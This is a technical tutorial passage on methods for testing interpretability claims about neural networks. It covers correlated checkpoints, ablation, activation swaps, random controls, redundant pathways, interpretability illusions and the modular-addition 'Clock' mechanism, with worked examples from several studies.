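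Two networks' activations don't always become more similar with further training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights but learned two sets of digits in opposite orders, then trained on identical data. After 50,000 further updates, their accuracies differed by an average of only 0.18 percentage points. The difference between their activations, measured as 1 minus CKA, was 0.15 after 10,000 updates and 0.19 after 50,000. With five pairs, that rise could be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of disappearing.

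Researchers should run the same tests on a network trained with shuffled labels, using the same inputs and schedule. If its activations settle just as early and recover just as well, stabilisation is not evidence that the network learned anything about the real categories.

Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent measurements in any of these tests. If a score fluctuates around a fixed level and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is ρ, fading by the same factor with each further checkpoint, then n checkpoints are worth about

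n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, 100 checkpoints are worth fewer than 3. For a score that wanders like a random walk, even this formula is too generous. The correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however many checkpoints the experimenter saves, so a unit that seems to track the loss closely may have nothing to do with it. Shuffling the checkpoints is too easy a control here, as shuffling was for the smooth quantities in the physics networks. A sounder method is to reduce each run to one number, such as the distance its activations moved between steps 9,000 and 10,000, and compare the 5 trained runs with 5 shuffled-label runs.

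## Intervening on the structure to see whether the network uses it

The network may not use the three clusters even if they pass every earlier test, meaning that they are real, training produced them, other runs have them, and they stay in place at a constant learning rate. This is because the network's answers depend only on what the output weights pick up from the activations.

If the example network has three outputs, the output layer multiplies the 64 activations by a 3 × 64 weight matrix. The activations can therefore change along at least 61 independent directions without affecting the outputs. With a single hidden layer, the experimenter can multiply the difference between two cluster centres by the output weights. If the result is close to zero, that difference has almost no effect on the outputs. In a deeper or recurrent network, the activations pass through further steps before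 the output, so the experimenter has to change them and measure the effect.

### Three ways to change the activations

Let h be the activations for one input and v a direction of length 1. The experimenter can:

- remove the direction, by giving every input the average value m along it: new h = h − (v · h − m) v
- move an activation from one cluster to another: new h = h + (centre of cluster 2 − centre of cluster 1)
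- swap in the value that another input, with activations h′, has along the direction: new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

When removing a direction v from a network's activations, it is safer to replace the values along v with their average than with zero. If those values normally run from 3 to 5, the later layers never received a zero there in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

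It is best to write down the expected change in the output before intervening. A fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the network uses the clusters, because almost any damage lowers accuracy. But if cluster 1 holds mostly animals and cluster 2 mostly vehicles, moving the 14 activations in cluster 1 to cluster 2 should change the answer from "animal" to "vehicle", and not to "building". In an invented example, 12 of the 14 answers become "vehicle", and none of 99 moves of the same length in random directions produces more than 4 such answers, so p = 1/100.

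A random direction of equal length can be an unfair control because removing it may remove much less of the activations' variance. Suppose the activations vary equally in 5 of their 64 dimensions and hardly at all in the rest. Removing a direction within those 5 removes 20% of the variance, while removing a random direction from all 64 removes only 1.6% on average. Removing the first will usually do more damage, whatever it represents. For a fairer control, the experimenter can draw directions with the same covariance as the activations, using the recipe for matched noise, or shuffle the concept labels and recompute the direction. If the experiment removes units instead, the control should remove the same number of random units from the same layers.

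Even a control with matched covariance can mislead. In a post on the forum LessWrong about work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stefan described pushing activations in the language model GPT-2 Small towards other real activations and towards random points with the same covariance, using pushes of equal length. Pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner, which suggested that the model was especially sensitive to meaningful directions. He later added a note that baseline effects he had found in further work might explain most of the difference.

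The same experiments showed that an activation can sit on a plateau, a region where small changes have little effect on the output. Rotating real activations in random directions barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A small push with no effect is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use a direction, and it makes sense to try pushes of several sizes on both the real direction and the controls.

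### When one random control isn't enough

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. The smallest model had eight layers of 16 heads and learned from simple stories, some of which mentioned a secret code that the model had to supply later. Xu picked out four heads in the first layer whose outputs had become much more varied as the model learned this task, then removed them.

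| Heads removed | Codes recalled | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The control shows that the damage depended on which four heads in that layer were removed. Removing all 16 hardly lowered recall any further, but it harmed the model's handling of ordinary text far more. The heads also compensated for one another, since removing only the most important one left recall at 59.6%.

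In a second run with another seed, the method picked heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut recall from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads picked in the first run instead cut recall to 25.1%, and Xu concluded that both runs use those four. But the random control reported for the second run used heads from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have reduced recall as much.

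Xu then tested larger models on induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, first with one random seed and then with 8 more.

| Model | Accuracy with no heads removed | Original control | Average of 8 new controls | Range of the new controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
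| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing random heads seemed to make the model nine times as accurate in the original control. None of the new controls reached that figure. Xu looked for a head or group of heads that caused the increase and found none.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But one control can't show how much controls vary. If the first draw in Pythia 1B had landed near 4%, it would have looked reassuring, and nobody would have discovered the range from 0.65% to 36.05%.

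Removing the induction heads left accuracy at 0.05% or less in all three models, below all nine controls in each. The usual formula gives p = 1/10 for each model. The three results together are more convincing, because if the chosen heads were no different from random ones, removing them would give the lowest accuracy in all three models only once in 1,000 times. Ten more controls per model could have lowered each p to 0.05.

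### A full case: looking for beliefs in Gemma

Suppose a text comes from a process with three hidden states, and a reader can only guess which state the process is in. The guess is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the middle for complete doubt. Earlier researchers had found such triangles in the activations of small transformers trained on artificial processes of this kind. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for them in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text.

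He first tested his method on a positive control, a small transformer trained on a mixture of five known processes. The method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, he grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by related directions, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. He then fitted shapes with different numbers of corners to each cluster's activity. Thirteen clusters passed the screening, eleven with three corners and two with four.

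For null clusters, Levinson sorted the features at random into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters and screened them the same way. Three passed, which suggests that the real clusters contain more of these shapes than chance produces, but also that about 3 of the 13 candidates might have passed by chance. The comparison is imperfect because the three null clusters that passed had 17, 47 and 51 features, while the real ones had between 4 and 26.

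A triangle can also appear when each feature covers its own region and the model doesn't represent any mixture. So Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the model's next word better than the best single feature did. He ran the test near the corners and in the interior. Five of the 13 real clusters passed at least one version, and none of the null clusters passed either.

Levinson calls this the central result, but three null clusters are too few to make it convincing. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, the five that passed, out of 16, would all be real 29% of the time. Some p-values were below 10⁻¹⁵, but they measure only how consistently the triangle did better across 50 possible next words within one cluster. The position in the triangle also draws on all the cluster's features, so it might beat a single feature just by pooling information. The null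 clusters had more features on average and still failed, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Levinson pushed the model's activations towards one corner and let it continue the text. A second language model judged whether the continuation matched the description of that corner. He tried three sizes of push and three ways of applying it, and reported the best combination. Only eight real clusters had corners with clear enough meanings for this test. These real clusters scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Without the null clusters, all eight positive scores could have been taken as evidence that the model uses the triangles.

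Of the eight clusters, one that seems to follow grammatical person had the highest steering score, 0.419, and was the only one that had passed the prediction test. If the two tests were unrelated, that cluster would still have scored highest about one time in eight.

Even this triangle is incomplete, because the judge couldn't recognise text from its third corner, which supposedly represents the second person. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the best single feature predicted better than the position in the triangle. Levinson describes his findings as preliminary evidence, from one layer of one model, and says confirming them would require texts where the hidden state is known.

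### When several explanations fit equally well

An intervention can have no effect because the network has a spare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B

so Y always equals X. Removing A (setting it to 0) changes nothing, because B still carries the input, and removing B changes nothing either. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time would conclude that both are idle, although removing both makes the output 0 for every input.

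Researchers often test a proposed circuit by removing everything outside it and checking that the output stays the same. The explanations "only A", "only B" and "both" all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't show which explanation is right, because A and B are interchangeable. To choose between them, the experimenter has to set the units one at a time and compare the output with what each explanation predicts.

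| Intervention | Actual output | Predicted by "only A" | Predicted by "only B" | Predicted by "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only "both" is right in every row. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 swaps in A's value from the other input, which is why swaps can distinguish between explanations when removal does not. If no such intervention is possible, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

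In this example we know where the redundant pathway is. An experimenter who didn't know could search for it by removing each of the 2,016 pairs of units, and even each of the 41,664 groups of three, but larger groups soon become too numerous to try. Redundant pathways may also operate only on some inputs.

Researchers often score a proposed algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that trying every swap is often impractical, so researchers use a random sample of inputs. Even when one algorithm scores high, an incompatible one can score just as high. According to *The Dead Salmons*, exhaustive searches in toy networks have found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random.

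The explanation can also depend on which inputs the experimenter happened to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by repeating the search for a circuit on many random subsets of the inputs and making a firm decision only about parts that are almost always in or almost always out. If each subset leaves out a share p of the inputs, and a firm decision requires agreement in more than a share τ of the searches, the decision holds for any change of up to

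log(1.5 − τ) / log p

inputs, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, that is 5 inputs. The guarantee covers small edits to a dataset, not a flaw that runs all the way through it. If nearly all the animal photographs show grass, a unit that responds to grass will be a stable part of the "animal" circuit.

### Swaps that wake an unused pathway

A swap can also succeed when the network doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

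hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always 0.

An input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units adds 2 to both, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit alone would give the same output. Swapping only the first unit has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping only the second has no effect, because it is 0 for both inputs. The combined swap changes the output because the difference in the first unit between the two inputs moves the second unit away from 0.

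Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to someone, so the model should answer "Mary". They searched automatically for the direction that best made the model behave as if the two names had changed places. They searched both the hidden units of one layer, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

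| What the researchers swapped | Hidden units of one layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, where "later steps" means the three attention heads that matter most for the task, the three figures are similar. For the hidden units, removing the part that the output weights map to zero eliminates most of the effect, and swapping all their values slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The layer's 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output and can contribute to an accidental result like this one.

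Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one and the other two the disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that in the real cases, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

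The two extra swaps take little compute and are informative, whatever one calls the effect. If swapping along one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole layer doesn't, the experimenter has found a way to control the network but has little evidence that the network normally works that way.

### A strong case: modular addition

The Clock, one of the two methods networks use to add numbers around a circle, came from a study in which many kinds of evidence agreed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

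For each frequency k, the network converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines and combines them using the angle-addition formulas. Its total score for a possible answer c is the sum of five Clock scores, cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency, with w = 2πk/113. Each Clock score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer gets −0.990, so the sum of the two scores is much lower than it is for the right answer.

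This account made exact predictions about the inside of the network. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the outputs, and in 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's variance. The researchers then intervened on the network, whose normal loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units with the formulas fitted to them | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
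| Remove all frequencies except the five from the outputs | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 10 directions in the hidden units that carry the five | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those 10 directions | 5.27 |

Without the 10 directions, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. The other frequencies are an imperfect control, though, because they are much weaker in the outputs. Discarding everything outside the proposed mechanism improved the network, which is stronger evidence, because the loss should have risen if the account had missed an important part of the computation.

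The five frequencies also helped explain a sudden change in training. The network fitted its training pairs early but failed on new ones until around step 10,000, when its accuracy rose sharply, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are missing, which shows how well the network can do by memorising. The measures divided training into three phases:

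1. Up to step 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies.
2. From step 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was coming to rely on the circular method.
3. From step 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution faded and test loss dropped suddenly.

The mechanism therefore grew gradually before the jump. But the researchers could calculate these measures only after finding the frequencies in the finished network, and they say they can't predict when a jump will happen.

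They examined five runs of this architecture. Each of the other four used three or four frequencies, and no two runs had the same set. In all four, removing the run's own frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it. Finding this pattern in five out of five runs supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that it holds in more than 55% of such runs. They found broadly similar results with other depths, prime numbers and amounts of training data.

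Zhong and colleagues later narrowed the claim by finding networks that solve the task with the Pizza instead of the Clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied other mathematical groups, for which more general matrices replace rotations. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, earlier studies found that simple networks with one hidden layer use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

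Networks learn multiplication modulo a prime as suddenly as they learn addition, but for multiplication the ordinary Fourier transform shows a dense mixture of frequencies with no obvious structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the transform, which suits addition. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if you write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A Fourier transform over the exponents shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and that its units form clean groups by frequency. An experimenter who had removed the ordinary frequencies one at a time would probably have concluded that the network had no simple mechanism.
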